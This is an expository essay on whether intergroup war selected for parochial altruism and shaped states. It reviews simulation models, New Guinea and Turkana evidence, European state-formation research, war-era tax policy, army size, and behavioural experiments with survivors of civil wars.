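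Neither altruism nor hostility to other groups does well alone. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of their group share, so they get back less than they gave up. Hostile people lose the gains from trading and sharing risks with other groups. Those who are not altruists also refuse to fight, so their hostility does nothing for their group.

The combination can spread because parochial altruists win wars. In each generation, the program pairs up the 20 groups. The probability that an encounter is hostile rises with the number of hostile people in the two groups. The probability that a hostile encounter becomes a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting.

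Suppose that parochial altruists make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and that the two groups meet as enemies. Under the rules in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, they have a 20% chance of going to war. If they do, A has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. In either case, about 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If A wins, half of the people left in B die too, and A's offspring take their places.

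The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two states:

- In the warlike state, two thirds of people are parochial altruists, and three quarters of encounters between groups are hostile.
- In the peaceful state, most people are tolerant but not altruistic. Only 4% are parochial altruists, and 24% of encounters are hostile.

Chance events occasionally moved the population from one state to the other, and the shift took less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6% of the population in each generation, which is plausible because it is less than a third of the estimate that Choi and Bowles drew from archaeology and anthropology. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists rarer, because both made the groups more alike.

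In this model, competition between groups can select for cooperation and for hatred of outsiders at the same time. To isolate the effect of war, Choi and Bowles kept the size of each group fixed except after a conquest. A generous and productive group therefore could not grow or send out more migrants, so altruism could help a group expand only through war. Real groups can also grow in peacetime, so the model does not show that peace makes people selfish.

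Choi and Bowles say they have no evidence that genes for these traits exist. They cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group. When someone treated a member of that group ungenerously, people punished the offender more severely if the offender was an outsider. This behaviour fits the model, but people could also have learned it. Choi and Bowles stress that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders.

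### The extinction of clans in New Guinea

Both models assume that groups often destroy or replace one another. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) looked for evidence of this in anthropologists' records of many clans among the farming peoples of New Guinea. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports their finding that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%. The median is close to Bowles's estimate for foragers, which implies that about 14% of groups lost a decisive war in each generation.

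Most members of a clan survive its extinction. Typically, the clan loses a war against a neighbour, and its people scatter and join other clans where they have relatives. If the refugees adopt their hosts' customs, these extinctions could produce strong selection on culture and very little on genes.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a useful custom could spread this way. Suppose that only clans without the custom die out, at a rate of 16.7% per generation, and that the surviving clans divide to fill the empty land. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.167), or 1.2, each generation. For the custom to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, the ratio has to grow 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes 24 generations, or 600 years at 25 years per generation. Starting from 1%, reaching 90% takes about 930 years.

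These are best-case estimates, since no real custom protects a clan completely. At the lowest rate in the sample, 1.6%, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 6,800 years. Extinction alone is too slow to explain customs that spread within a few generations, but fast enough to have mattered over the thousands of years since farming began.

Critics of Turchin's theory often ask why New Guinea never developed large states. It has had farming for almost as long as the Middle East, and by one estimate war kills 35% of the men among the Mae Enga, a highland people. Turchin answers that the wars are too small in scale. Clans mostly fight other clans that speak the same language, and whole peoples rarely disappear, as the island's more than 1,000 languages show. He contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where a few successful peoples repeatedly spread their languages over thousands of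 kilometres. He attributes the difference to New Guinea's mountains and forests, which make conquest difficult.

This answer fits the low values of F between Kenyan clans. Even frequent extinction changes little if the clans that die out are replaced by clans with nearly the same customs. But the number of languages is an imperfect guide to how fast institutions spread, because a people can copy how a neighbour organizes its warriors and keep its own language. Turchin also offers the explanation after the fact, to account for a case that seemed to contradict his theory.

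### Raiding and cooperation among Kenyan herders

The Turkana raid other peoples for cattle, although they have no government that could conscript them. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied these raids in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011). Drawing on this research, Handley and Mathew report that raiding causes 20% of all male deaths in one Turkana area, and half of the deaths of adult men. Men of the same age group beat and fine warriors who behave like cowards, and people may later refuse to help these warriors.

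Punishment of this kind lowers the net cost of cooperating, which F > c/b treats as fixed. A man who expects a beating for hanging back may do better by fighting, so cooperation can last even if F is low. But then his fighting is weak evidence of his values. The Turkana evidence shows that people without a state can build effective cooperative institutions, but not that raiders are more generous than other people. Researchers have studied that question more directly through experiments with survivors of modern wars.

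Punishment also does not determine whom people have to help. Turkana norms forbid raids on nearly a million other Turkana, most of them strangers, but encourage raids on other peoples. Handley and Mathew argue that competition between cultures explains this difference. Groups whose members do not steal from one another keep more of their animals and grow, while groups that allow such theft decline. If so, norms should require people to help those who share their culture, and cooperation should become rarer as cultural differences grow.

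To test this prediction, they asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about norms, on subjects such as raiding, crime and family life, and used the answers to calculate F between groups. Participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group. In one, the stranger needed a share of the water from a well.

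People approved of cooperation with a stranger less often when the stranger's culture differed more from their own. An increase in F, the measure of cultural difference, from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted probability of approval. Differences in norms about raiding had the strongest effect, as one would expect if war had shaped the norms.

The test is weaker than it seems, because the study assigned the same average F to almost everyone who judged a story about another ethnic group. It therefore mostly compares three kinds of stranger. Many theories predict its main finding, that people feel more obliged to help their own people than foreigners. For example, people who already cooperate may come to share norms because they spend time together and learn from one another.

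Distance is also hard to separate from culture, since the two are correlated at 0.93. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms predict cooperation best, yet have the weakest correlation with distance (0.63). They also argue that mutual benefit alone cannot explain the norms. All four peoples would gain if cattle raids ended, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, but the raids continue.

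The Rendille are an exception. They approved of helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, although they are culturally closer to other Rendille. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on the friendship of the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that the elders may have deliberately shaped these norms. In this case, the threat of war seems to have encouraged cooperation across a cultural boundary.

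All of these results measure what people say is right, not how often they share a well with a stranger when sharing leaves them worse off.

### How much prehistoric foragers fought

The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Brian Ferguson have argued that war is a recent invention, which would leave it little time to shape human nature. Others believe war is older than our species. The two sides disagree partly about samples like Bowles's.

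Bowles lists several reasons his sample may overrepresent war. Highly mobile foragers usually did not bury their dead, so ancient cemeteries are not representative of them. Archaeologists are more likely to publish evidence of a massacre than of its absence. They also often cannot tell whether a victim was killed by an enemy group or by a neighbour.

Other biases lead to underestimates of warfare. Army surgeons who treated arrow wounds during the American Indian Wars found that fewer than a third of the arrows hit bone, so most arrow wounds would leave no trace on a skeleton. Most skeletons are also badly incomplete. In one museum collection of prehistoric Californians, more than 90% of the bones are missing. Records of living foragers can also understate warfare, because some peoples who appear peaceful may have stopped fighting only after a state intervened.

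Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, finds that each side of the debate over war's origins tends to overlook findings that support the other. He defines war broadly, as coalitions from one group killing members of another, a definition that also includes killings by wolves and chimpanzees. Some researchers add that the attackers must be willing to kill any member of the enemy group, which would exclude revenge on a particular murderer.

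Glowacki concludes that neither chimpanzees nor bonobos are a reliable guide to early humans. Chimpanzees kill members of other groups. Researchers have never seen bonobos do this, and have seen bonobos from different groups share food. Humans are equally closely related to both species. Chimpanzees and bonobos developed these differences after they split from each other about two million years ago, and our ancestors had already split from theirs more than six million years ago.

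He finds better evidence that both small-scale war and cooperation between groups existed before farming and permanent settlement. He also points out that war can affect evolution even if it is rare, which is consistent with Bowles's formula, where the death rate cancels out in the case of warriors.

Cooperation between groups is a bigger problem for models of war than a low death rate would be. If foragers regularly depended on neighbouring groups for food in bad years, selection would also have favoured people who got on well with outsiders. Choi and Bowles include such benefits in their model, but they had to assume how large the benefits were, because nobody knows how much foragers gained from friendly neighbours compared with what they could take by force.

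### Whether societies reproduce as groups

Another objection is that societies do not reproduce as organisms do. An animal's offspring inherit a nearly complete set of its genes, whereas a society influenced by another usually adopts only some of the other's customs. Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016) make this point about religious syncretism, in which people combine parts of a foreign religion with their own. They argue that cultural group selection may not explain why people adopt one trait and not another.

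A people may, for example, copy a powerful neighbour's prayers but not the tax system that made it powerful. The 2013 simulation of Old World empires avoided this problem by having a conquered community copy all of the attacker's traits.

Selection between groups can still occur when societies copy only some of each other's customs. The Price equation follows one trait at a time, so whole cultures need not reproduce. Groups with the trait need only contribute more to the next generation of that trait, whether through children, conquest, refugees or imitators. Partial copying can even help, since a people can adopt a useful custom without the harmful ones that accompany it. But it does make it harder to draw conclusions from the success of a whole society, because a society's expansion does not show which of its customs were responsible, or that others copied them.

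Supporters of cultural group selection also reply that selection between groups doesn't require the members of failed groups to die, since successful groups can absorb them, as clans in New Guinea do. Bownds (2009), in *Prosociality in large human groups more*, quotes Bell and colleagues' conclusion that selection on culture can be strong under the same conditions that make selection on genes weak.

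Imitation could also be much faster than extinction. A clan that sees its neighbours prosper can adopt their rules within a few years, without waiting for a war. But people who copy a rule because they expect to benefit may be acting only in their own interest, and they may copy a neighbour's way of exploiting outsiders as readily as its way of sharing food. So when a custom spread by imitation, we also need to know what it did for the group and whether people kept to it when it went against their own interests.

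## Whether war made states more inclusive or more coercive

Unlike the Turkana, people in states have rulers, who can force them to pay and fight or offer them something in return. We therefore can't tell from a victory whether the soldiers fought willingly. Some rulers gave taxpayers and soldiers new rights to win wars, while others shut down representative assemblies for the same purpose. Rulers generally seem to have shared power when they needed help from many people who could withhold it, and some took that power back once they no longer needed the help.

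### Tilly's theory

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war built European states, summed up in his phrase "war made the state, and the state made war". In his account, rulers did not set out to build states. They wanted to defeat their rivals, and the rest followed:

1. War requires soldiers, weapons and food, so rulers take more from the people they control.
2. They also encourage merchants and bankers to grow rich, because these can lend them money and sell them supplies.
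3. Collecting taxes and repaying loans takes officials, records and courts, which remain after the war ends.
4. A ruler who has these can fight larger wars, and neighbours have to keep up or lose territory.

Tilly put war-making on the same continuum as banditry and gangland rivalry, so his theory does not require anyone to become fairer or more trusting. But in his account some subjects can bargain with their rulers, because a banker can refuse a loan and a town can demand privileges before it pays a tax.

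How much rulers bargained depended on the local economy. According to *Millennium of European State Formation*, a review of Tilly's work, rulers of large farming regions where people used little money could raise taxes only by forcing peasants, who gained little from the state, to give up part of their harvest. Rulers with rich towns could borrow and buy what they needed. Tilly thought the most successful states combined the two methods, an approach he called "capitalized coercion", and became the model for the national states of the nineteenth century.

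A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, argues that Tilly exaggerates the role of force, because most early modern rulers could not simply threaten people into paying. Their main problem was getting towns, nobles and allies to pool their resources, and the post concludes that "cooperation, not capital, is the converse of coercion". If so, even a theory that treats rulers as gangsters has to explain why people worked together.

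### When war led rulers to build tax systems

European kings fought one another throughout the Middle Ages without building strong states. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) argue that war encourages rulers to build tax systems only when winning depends on money.

Money became more important after gunpowder spread. Within hours, cannon could destroy walls that had withstood year-long sieges. Defenders responded with low fortresses of earth and brick, which were very expensive, and rulers began to keep trained soldiers year-round. European governments regularly spent 80% or more of their budgets on the military. The combined revenue of the major powers rose from 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 to 4,400 tons in about 1780.

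In Gennaioli and Voth's model, two rulers decide how much to spend on centralizing their taxes, which means buying off or fighting local nobles. If their revenues are R₁ and R₂ and they are otherwise equal, the first ruler's chance of winning a war is:

R₁^λ / (R₁^λ + R₂^λ)

The constant λ measures how much money matters. If λ is 1, a ruler with twice the enemy's revenue has two-to-one odds of winning. If λ is 3, the odds are eight to one. Suppose the rulers are equally rich, and one of them could raise one more unit of revenue in each of two periods.

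1. In peace, the ruler enjoys the extra unit in both periods, so it is worth 2.
2. In war, the first unit goes to the army. The ruler keeps the second only after a victory, which has a probability of one half, so it is worth ½.
3. The larger army also improves the chance of winning, and the winner takes both states' revenue. This is worth λ/2.
4. The threat of war therefore makes a tax system more attractive when ½ + λ/2 is greater than 2, which means that λ must be greater than 3.

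Below that value, the threat of war discourages rulers from building tax systems, because an enemy may capture the revenue. Above it, rulers of cohesive countries invest heavily in them. Rulers of divided countries, who would have to pay more to overcome local opposition, may give up because their chances of winning are too low.

Gennaioli and Voth tested the first part of the argument on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time. After 1650, it won more often, and its chance of winning rose with its revenue advantage. This contrast is uncertain because only 38 of the 257 battles with enough data for the main regression took place before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue was 0.45 before that date and 0.62 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The later figure converts roughly to a λ of about 1 for a single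 battle, which is well below 3, although a small advantage in each battle can add up over a long war.

They then compared how much states taxed their people, measured in days of an urban worker's wages per person. Between 1500 and 1780, this rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days in England but fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. They treated a state as divided if its territory was large, was ethnically mixed or had contained many independent states in 1300. After 1650, taxes fell from one half-century to the next in a third of cases for divided states and an eighth for cohesive ones. As money became more important in war, revenue rose about two and a half times as steeply in cohesive states as in divided ones.

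These regressions use just 53 observations, each covering one state in one period, and Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not proving causation. The results do fit Galor's point that war strengthens some societies and weakens others. But "cohesive" here means that few regional elites obstructed the ruler, and does not measure whether ordinary people trusted one another.

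The same data show that rulers could raise money with or without consent. States that placed more limits on their rulers collected more tax, about 1.2 days' wages per person for each extra point on the scale of limits. Gennaioli and Voth suggest that good institutions reduce opposition to central taxes, so rulers who want a strong tax system have a reason to accept limits. Britain, with its powerful Parliament, fits this explanation. But Prussia more than doubled the taxes it collected in Silesia after taking the province from Austria in 1740. Historians credit this to salaried officials and to the suppression of the Silesian Estates, the assembly that had represented regional interests. Seshat's governance score counts things like officials and courts, so it would not distinguish taxation with consent from taxation without it.

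Requiring consent could also weaken a state. In Poland, the assembly of nobles had to agree unanimously, which blocked reform, and Poland's neighbours eventually divided the whole country among themselves.

### Small states among large ones

Tilly also expected war to eliminate small states. These included the city republics and leagues of towns in which citizens had some say in government. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) tests this prediction with maps of every European state between 1100 and 1790. Abramson counts a territory as a state if it had its own executive, could tax its people and was free of foreign occupation. This definition includes many tiny members of the Holy Roman Empire that historians often leave out.

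The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th.

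Abramson argues that small states multiplied in the belt of trading towns from the Low Countries to northern Italy because wealth could buy soldiers, while large states formed where there were few towns. Before the French Revolution, a rich city could hire a mercenary captain and his men for a season. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60% greater than France's. To test whether towns caused the fragmentation, he used random changes in climate that made some areas better for growing cereals and so able to support more people.

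Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, answered by combining Abramson's borders with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. They measured the concentration of territory by squaring each state's share of Europe and adding up the results:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is the probability that two places chosen at random belong to the same state. Suppose one empire holds half a continent and 50 small states hold 1% each. The median state is tiny, but the index is 0.255, almost entirely because of the empire. In Europe, the index rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790.

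Cederman and colleagues also found that large states gained far more territory in wartime than in peacetime. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear during wars, while large ones were more likely to disappear in peacetime, when royal families could merge their lands by marriage or inheritance. Prussia grew mainly through war, but France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting.

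Both studies can be right, because most states stayed small while a few large states that often fought held a growing share of the land. Neither study shows which kind of government did better, because Abramson's small states include bishoprics and the lands of minor lords as well as self-governing towns.

His history of the town leagues is more informative. It shows that cities could raise large forces by agreement but had trouble commanding them. In 1385, the Swabian League of German cities raised more than 12,000 infantry, as many as a major power. Three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller army, partly because some forty commissioners had to agree to its manoeuvres. The Hanseatic League of trading cities could not make all its members join its war against Denmark in 1360.

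### Rulers who did without consent

In much of medieval Europe, a ruler who wanted a new tax needed the consent of an assembly of nobles, clergy and townspeople. The political scientist Brian Downing argued in *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) that heavy warfare destroyed many of these assemblies. Where rulers had to raise large armies from their own territory, they built military bureaucracies that could collect taxes without an assembly's consent.

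Prussia is his clearest example. In 1653, the Estates of Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian kingdom, granted the Elector Frederick William money for an army. In return, he confirmed the nobles' power over their peasants, who could not refuse. When war came two years later, he collected taxes without the Estates' consent, and the full assembly never met again. The nobles, whose support he needed most, kept their privileges and came to supply many of the army's officers.

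France followed a similar path. The Estates General, the national assembly, did not meet between 1615 and 1789, and the king's officials took over much of the work of raising money in the provinces, although some provincial assemblies survived. The French tax system was less efficient than Prussia's. Gennaioli and Voth note that private contractors still collected taxes until the Revolution, and that many exemptions reduced revenue.

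England and the Dutch Republic fought long and expensive wars but kept their assemblies. Downing argues that this was because they did not have to take as much from a poor rural population. The sea protected England, and both countries could draw on trade, loans and allies. This qualifies the idea that rulers share power when they need people. Merchants could move their money or refuse to lend it, so rulers had to win them over. Serfs had fewer ways to refuse, and a desperate ruler with an army could take more from them.

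China's Warring States period, which ended in 221 BCE, shows that bargains between rulers and subjects can lapse after a war is won. Victoria Tin-bor Hui compared this period with early modern Europe in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). Competing rulers needed huge peasant armies, and offered land and some legal protection in return for service. The state of Qin went furthest in organizing its people for war, and conquered all its rivals. Discontented subjects then had no rival state to turn to. The emperor continued to demand soldiers and labour for enormous projects, but the earlier bargains lapsed. Rebellions broke out in 209 BCE, and the dynasty soon fell.

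Qin is also a problem for Gennaioli and Voth, who list China in this period among the places where frequent war did not produce highly capable, centralized states. Hui describes a state that registered its population, appointed its own local officials and conscripted peasants on a scale that European kings could not match for many centuries. If she is right, rulers can build a powerful state even when winning wars depends more on men than on money.

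In Latin America, war often made states neither more inclusive nor more coercive. Miguel Centeno, a sociologist, argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that governments there mostly fought limited wars and paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties. They did not build the means to tax their people, so they did not have to bargain with the public over taxes. Regional elites distrusted one another, and many feared arming the poor. The wars left governments weak and in debt.

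*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists several explanations that scholars have proposed for such failures. Rivalry may strengthen a state only if it is already fairly capable, its land is populous enough to be worth defending at great cost, or its people are united enough to pool their resources. These explanations overlap, and the last resembles Galor's view that war expands cooperation only where people already have cooperative habits.

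Evidence from other regions is another reason not to treat Europe as typical. Cederman and colleagues cite research which found that wars in Africa produced "special-interest states", with a high capacity to tax but also a high level of internal conflict. They also cite a study by Huang and Kang, who argue that East Asian states in the first millennium CE developed mainly by copying and learning from one another. States that develop this way can adopt a neighbour's tax system without adopting any limits on the ruler's power.

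### Inequality in early societies

The European cases come too late to show whether early competition favoured equality or hierarchy, because by 1500 people in much of the world had lived under kings and nobles for thousands of years. To find out, researchers have to compare older or smaller societies.

In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), Joseph Watts and colleagues studied human sacrifice, one of the harshest forms of coercion, in 93 traditional Austronesian cultures. Austronesian languages are spoken from Madagascar to Easter Island. Human sacrifice occurred in 25% of the societies without inherited rank, 37% of those where people inherited rank but could change it during their lives, and 67% of those where they had little chance of changing it. Chiefs and priests ordered and carried out the killings, and the victims were typically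 people of low status, such as slaves.

Watts and colleagues used a language family tree to estimate the order in which cultures gained and lost human sacrifice and social hierarchy. They found that societies with human sacrifice were less likely to lose inherited rank and more likely to develop rigid classes. They concluded that elites used ritual killing to frighten people into obedience. The order of these changes is an inference, because nobody observed most of them. The study suggests how a hierarchy can last, but it does not show that hierarchical societies defeated equal ones. In the 2022 Seshat regressions, human sacrifice did not help predict the growth of states.

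*The Spread of Inequality* (2011), a simulation study by Deborah Rogers, Omkar Deshpande and Marcus Feldman, suggests another way for inequality to spread. It compares societies that share resources equally with societies in which upper classes take more. The unequal societies were less stable, but this instability drove people to migrate, and they took their social system with them. When the food supply varied from year to year, unequal societies also survived shortages better, because the lower classes starved first and the upper classes and institutions survived, while in equal societies everyone went hungry.

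This is cultural group selection, but it spreads a way to shift losses onto the weak and doesn't require anyone to be generous. The simulation shows only that the process is possible, though Rogers and colleagues found modest support for its predictions in existing studies.

Some large premodern states served their subjects fairly well. The anthropologists Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher compared 30 premodern states in *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States* (2008), scoring each on the public goods it provided, the quality of its administration and the limits on its rulers. Rulers who depended on taxes from ordinary subjects tended to provide more public goods and accept more limits than rulers who could live off their own estates, trade monopolies or foreign conquests.

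This matches the contrast between bargaining and coercion in Europe and extends it to states elsewhere. The direction of cause and effect is uncertain, since people may also pay taxes more willingly to a government that already treats them well. Prussia does not fit the pattern well, because its rulers relied heavily on taxes from their own subjects and still dismantled the assembly. Dependence on taxes makes a state more inclusive only if it gives taxpayers some power to refuse.

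Turchin holds that competition between societies produced both oppression and welfare, and in *Ultrasociety* (2016) he suggested that oppression came first. War leaders turned themselves into despots, and the earliest states were extremely unequal, with god-kings and human sacrifice. These societies were fragile because most people had little reason to defend them. As warfare grew more intense, it favoured rulers and religions that treated subjects somewhat better.

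His sequence is consistent with both the evidence on sacrifice and the growth of public goods. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since either a despotic state or a generous one can count as a product of war. To test it, researchers would need to check whether despotic states lost more often to states that treated their people better, after accounting for other differences such as size and weapons. *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* likewise describes the state as both constructive and coercive.

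### Conscription and taxes on the rich

The world wars provide a more direct test of whether rulers reward people for their help. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) collected top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013 to find out whether democracy or war leads governments to tax the rich heavily.

*Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of the book, reports that in countries that mobilized mass armies for the First World War, the average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In countries that did not mobilize, it rose from 10% to 17%. Over the whole period, mass mobilization was associated with an increase of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate. Giving all men the vote had no such effect. The results for inheritance taxes are similar.

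The war did not simply raise everyone's taxes by the same proportion. In Britain, the share of income that people paid in tax changed as follows:

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% |

Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to ideas of fairness. When the state conscripts poor young men while the rich stay home and profit, people feel that the rich owe something in return. Politicians made this argument openly. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, opponents demanded the "conscription of wealth", and in July it introduced an income tax bill. In the British Parliament, arguments that taxes should compensate for unequal treatment by the state made up less than 6% of arguments about tax fairness before the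 war and 62% during it.

Hemel, the reviewer, doubts that fairness explains the change. He argues that if soldiers deserve compensation, everyone who stays at home should pay more tax, not only the rich. Britain's top tax rates peaked in 1920 and 1921, after the fighting had ended, and the top rate in the United States stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War. Many of the rich men who paid it had fought in the Second World War.

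Hemel offers a simpler explanation. Armies needed enormous numbers of men, most of whom came from the poor and middle classes, and workers can demand more when they are scarce. The speeches about fairness may have disguised a bargain for soldiers. Hemel admits that this does not explain the high taxes after the war either. But if the explanation is right, war changed institutions by changing who had power, without necessarily making anyone care more about fairness.

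Elections probably affected how well people could use that power. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's regressions, which compares each country with itself over time, mobilization raised the top rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point elsewhere. In another, which controls for the previous tax rate, the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage expect demands for compensation to be strongest in democracies, where people believe the state should treat citizens as equals.

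A wealthy elite could limit the bargain. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. *War mobilization or war destruction?* attributes some of the variation to physical damage, because the need to rebuild weakened the case for taxing potential investors where war had destroyed much of a country's capital. Scheve and Stasavage dispute the importance of damage, since Britain and the United States, which suffered relatively little, responded to mobilization about as strongly as badly damaged countries such as France.

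### How technology changed the value of soldiers

If rulers share power when they need many willing people, technology should strongly affect how much power they share, because it determines how many people an army can use. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measured the size of the armed forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. The table gives the averages for years when these powers were at war.

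| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, armies relied on wagons to haul food and ammunition. Most lived off the land they marched through, so an army of a million would have quickly starved. Railways removed this limit. Onorato and colleagues found that great powers at war had about two million more men under arms after 1859, when France made the first major use of railways in a campaign. The share of the population in the armed forces rose by about two percentage points. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. After about 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, the share fell by about two points.

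Onorato and colleagues found no general increase in the size of armies after 1789, although many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution, which called on the whole nation to fight. The French levy of 1793 was a brief emergency measure, and under Napoleon the wealthy could again pay someone to serve in their place. Most great powers did not adopt universal conscription until the late nineteenth century or later. Nationalism may have made people more willing to fight, but governments could not supply millions of soldiers until they had railways.

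The evidence is better for railways than for missiles. Governments that wanted large armies might have built more track for them, which would exaggerate the effect of railways. Onorato and colleagues answer that governments expecting war tended to take over existing railways instead of building more. They have no similar answer for cruise missiles, which arrived at about the same time as many other precise or long-range weapons. Few great-power wars took place after 1970, and the results also change considerably when Onorato and colleagues leave out both world wars.

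Large armies did not always bring political rights. Before conscription became universal, recruiters often looked for men too poor to have a better choice, and officers used severe punishments to deter desertion. Rulers with enough money could hire foreigners instead of recruiting their own subjects. About half of the Dutch army in its long war against Spain was foreign, as were more than four fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several battles of the Thirty Years War.

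When states did draw on the whole population, they often granted people more equal rights. Several countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. But states could treat people more equally without giving them a say in government. In China, Communist soldiers in the 1940s fought for a movement that was taking land from landlords but did not offer free elections. Tsarist Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874, more than thirty years before it had an elected parliament.

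Onorato and colleagues found that democracies mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population for war than other great powers did. Rights may make people more willing to serve, or governments that need more soldiers may grant more rights. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, an inclusive state can have a military advantage when army size matters.

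Precise long-range weapons reduce that advantage, and some writers expect AI to reduce rulers' need for people much further. So far, political rights have not simply followed the size of armies. Top tax rates have fallen a long way since the 1970s, as one would expect if potential soldiers had lost bargaining power. But many countries in southern Europe, Latin America and eastern Europe became democracies during the same decades, while mass armies were going out of use. Citizens who can vote, strike and sue can defend a bargain with their rulers in ways that the conscripts of Qin could not.

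## How living through war changes cooperation

Because conscription and taxes are compulsory, they don't show how willing people are to contribute. To learn whether war changes cooperative values, economists and psychologists have surveyed survivors of modern wars and asked them to divide real money with strangers. Early studies found that people who had suffered more violence were more generous and more active in their communities. Later research supports only part of this. The most consistent findings now are that violence ties people more closely to their own side and makes them more hostile to the enemy.

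These studies measure how people change after an attack, so a rise in generosity among survivors does not show that selection favoured generous people.

### Games, surveys and comparisons

Surveys ask people whether they vote, attend village meetings, belong to local groups and trust others. Because people may join a group for their own benefit, researchers also use games with real stakes:

- In a dictator game, one player divides money with an anonymous partner, who has no say.
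- In an ultimatum game, the partner can reject the division, and then neither player gets anything.
- In a trust game, the researcher triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return.
- In a public goods game, each player can pay into a common pot. Paying in costs the player money but earns more for the group as a whole.

The dictator game comes closest to measuring a cooperative value, since the giver cannot expect anything back. In the other games, people may cooperate because of what they expect others to do.

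Researchers cannot expose people to war at random, so they compare people from the same country, and often the same village, who suffered different amounts of violence. For example, John Bellows and Edward Miguel used a survey of more than 10,000 households in Sierra Leone, where a civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. About 44% of the people surveyed said the war had killed a member of their household. People from households that had directly experienced violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote.

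### The 2016 synthesis

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the original data from 16 studies of this kind. Exposure to violence raised a combined index of cooperation by 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

Generosity and fairness in the games rose by more (0.18). Community leadership and membership of local groups also seemed to rise, though these estimates were less certain. Trust and voting did not change. These figures come from a model in which the effect can differ from war to war. The effects did not fade over the years the studies covered.

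Exposure to war raised cooperative behaviour by about 0.24 standard deviations when the partner in a game came from the player's own group, such as the same village or class. When the partner was an outsider, the effect was only 0.04 and not statistically significant. This looks like parochial cooperation, but without the hostility to outsiders in Choi and Bowles's model. Only four estimates involved outsiders, and most of the studies did not test behaviour towards the wartime enemy.

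One study of young football players in Sierra Leone found signs of antagonism. Players who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates in a dictator game, but not to their opponents, and they were more likely to get a yellow or red card.

The civil war in Tajikistan, where neighbours had often fought one another, had a different effect. More than a decade later, people who had experienced violence sent less money to an anonymous person from their own village in a trust game. The drop was largest where the opposing sides lived side by side. Yet the same people were more likely to join local groups, whose members they could choose. People may not see their village as their own group if former enemies live there too.

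### Burundi

In *Violent conflict and behavior* (2012), Voors, Nillesen and colleagues tested nearly 300 heads of household in 35 rural communities in Burundi. The country's civil war began in 1993 and killed more than 300,000 people. Armed groups had attacked 24 of the communities, in some cases killing up to 15% of the inhabitants.

Each person made six choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner from the same community. The researchers gave a score of 0 to someone who always took the most for themselves, 100 to someone who always gave the partner the most, and 50 to someone who maximized the total for both. The average score was 27.

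People in harder-hit communities scored higher. With controls for factors such as literacy, land and distance to market, each additional 1% of the population killed was associated with a score about 1.7 points higher. A community that lost a tenth of its people would score about 17 points above one that lost nobody. Without the controls, the difference would be 9 to 11 points. Within the same village, people whose own households had suffered more also gave more, but the result was only marginally significant.

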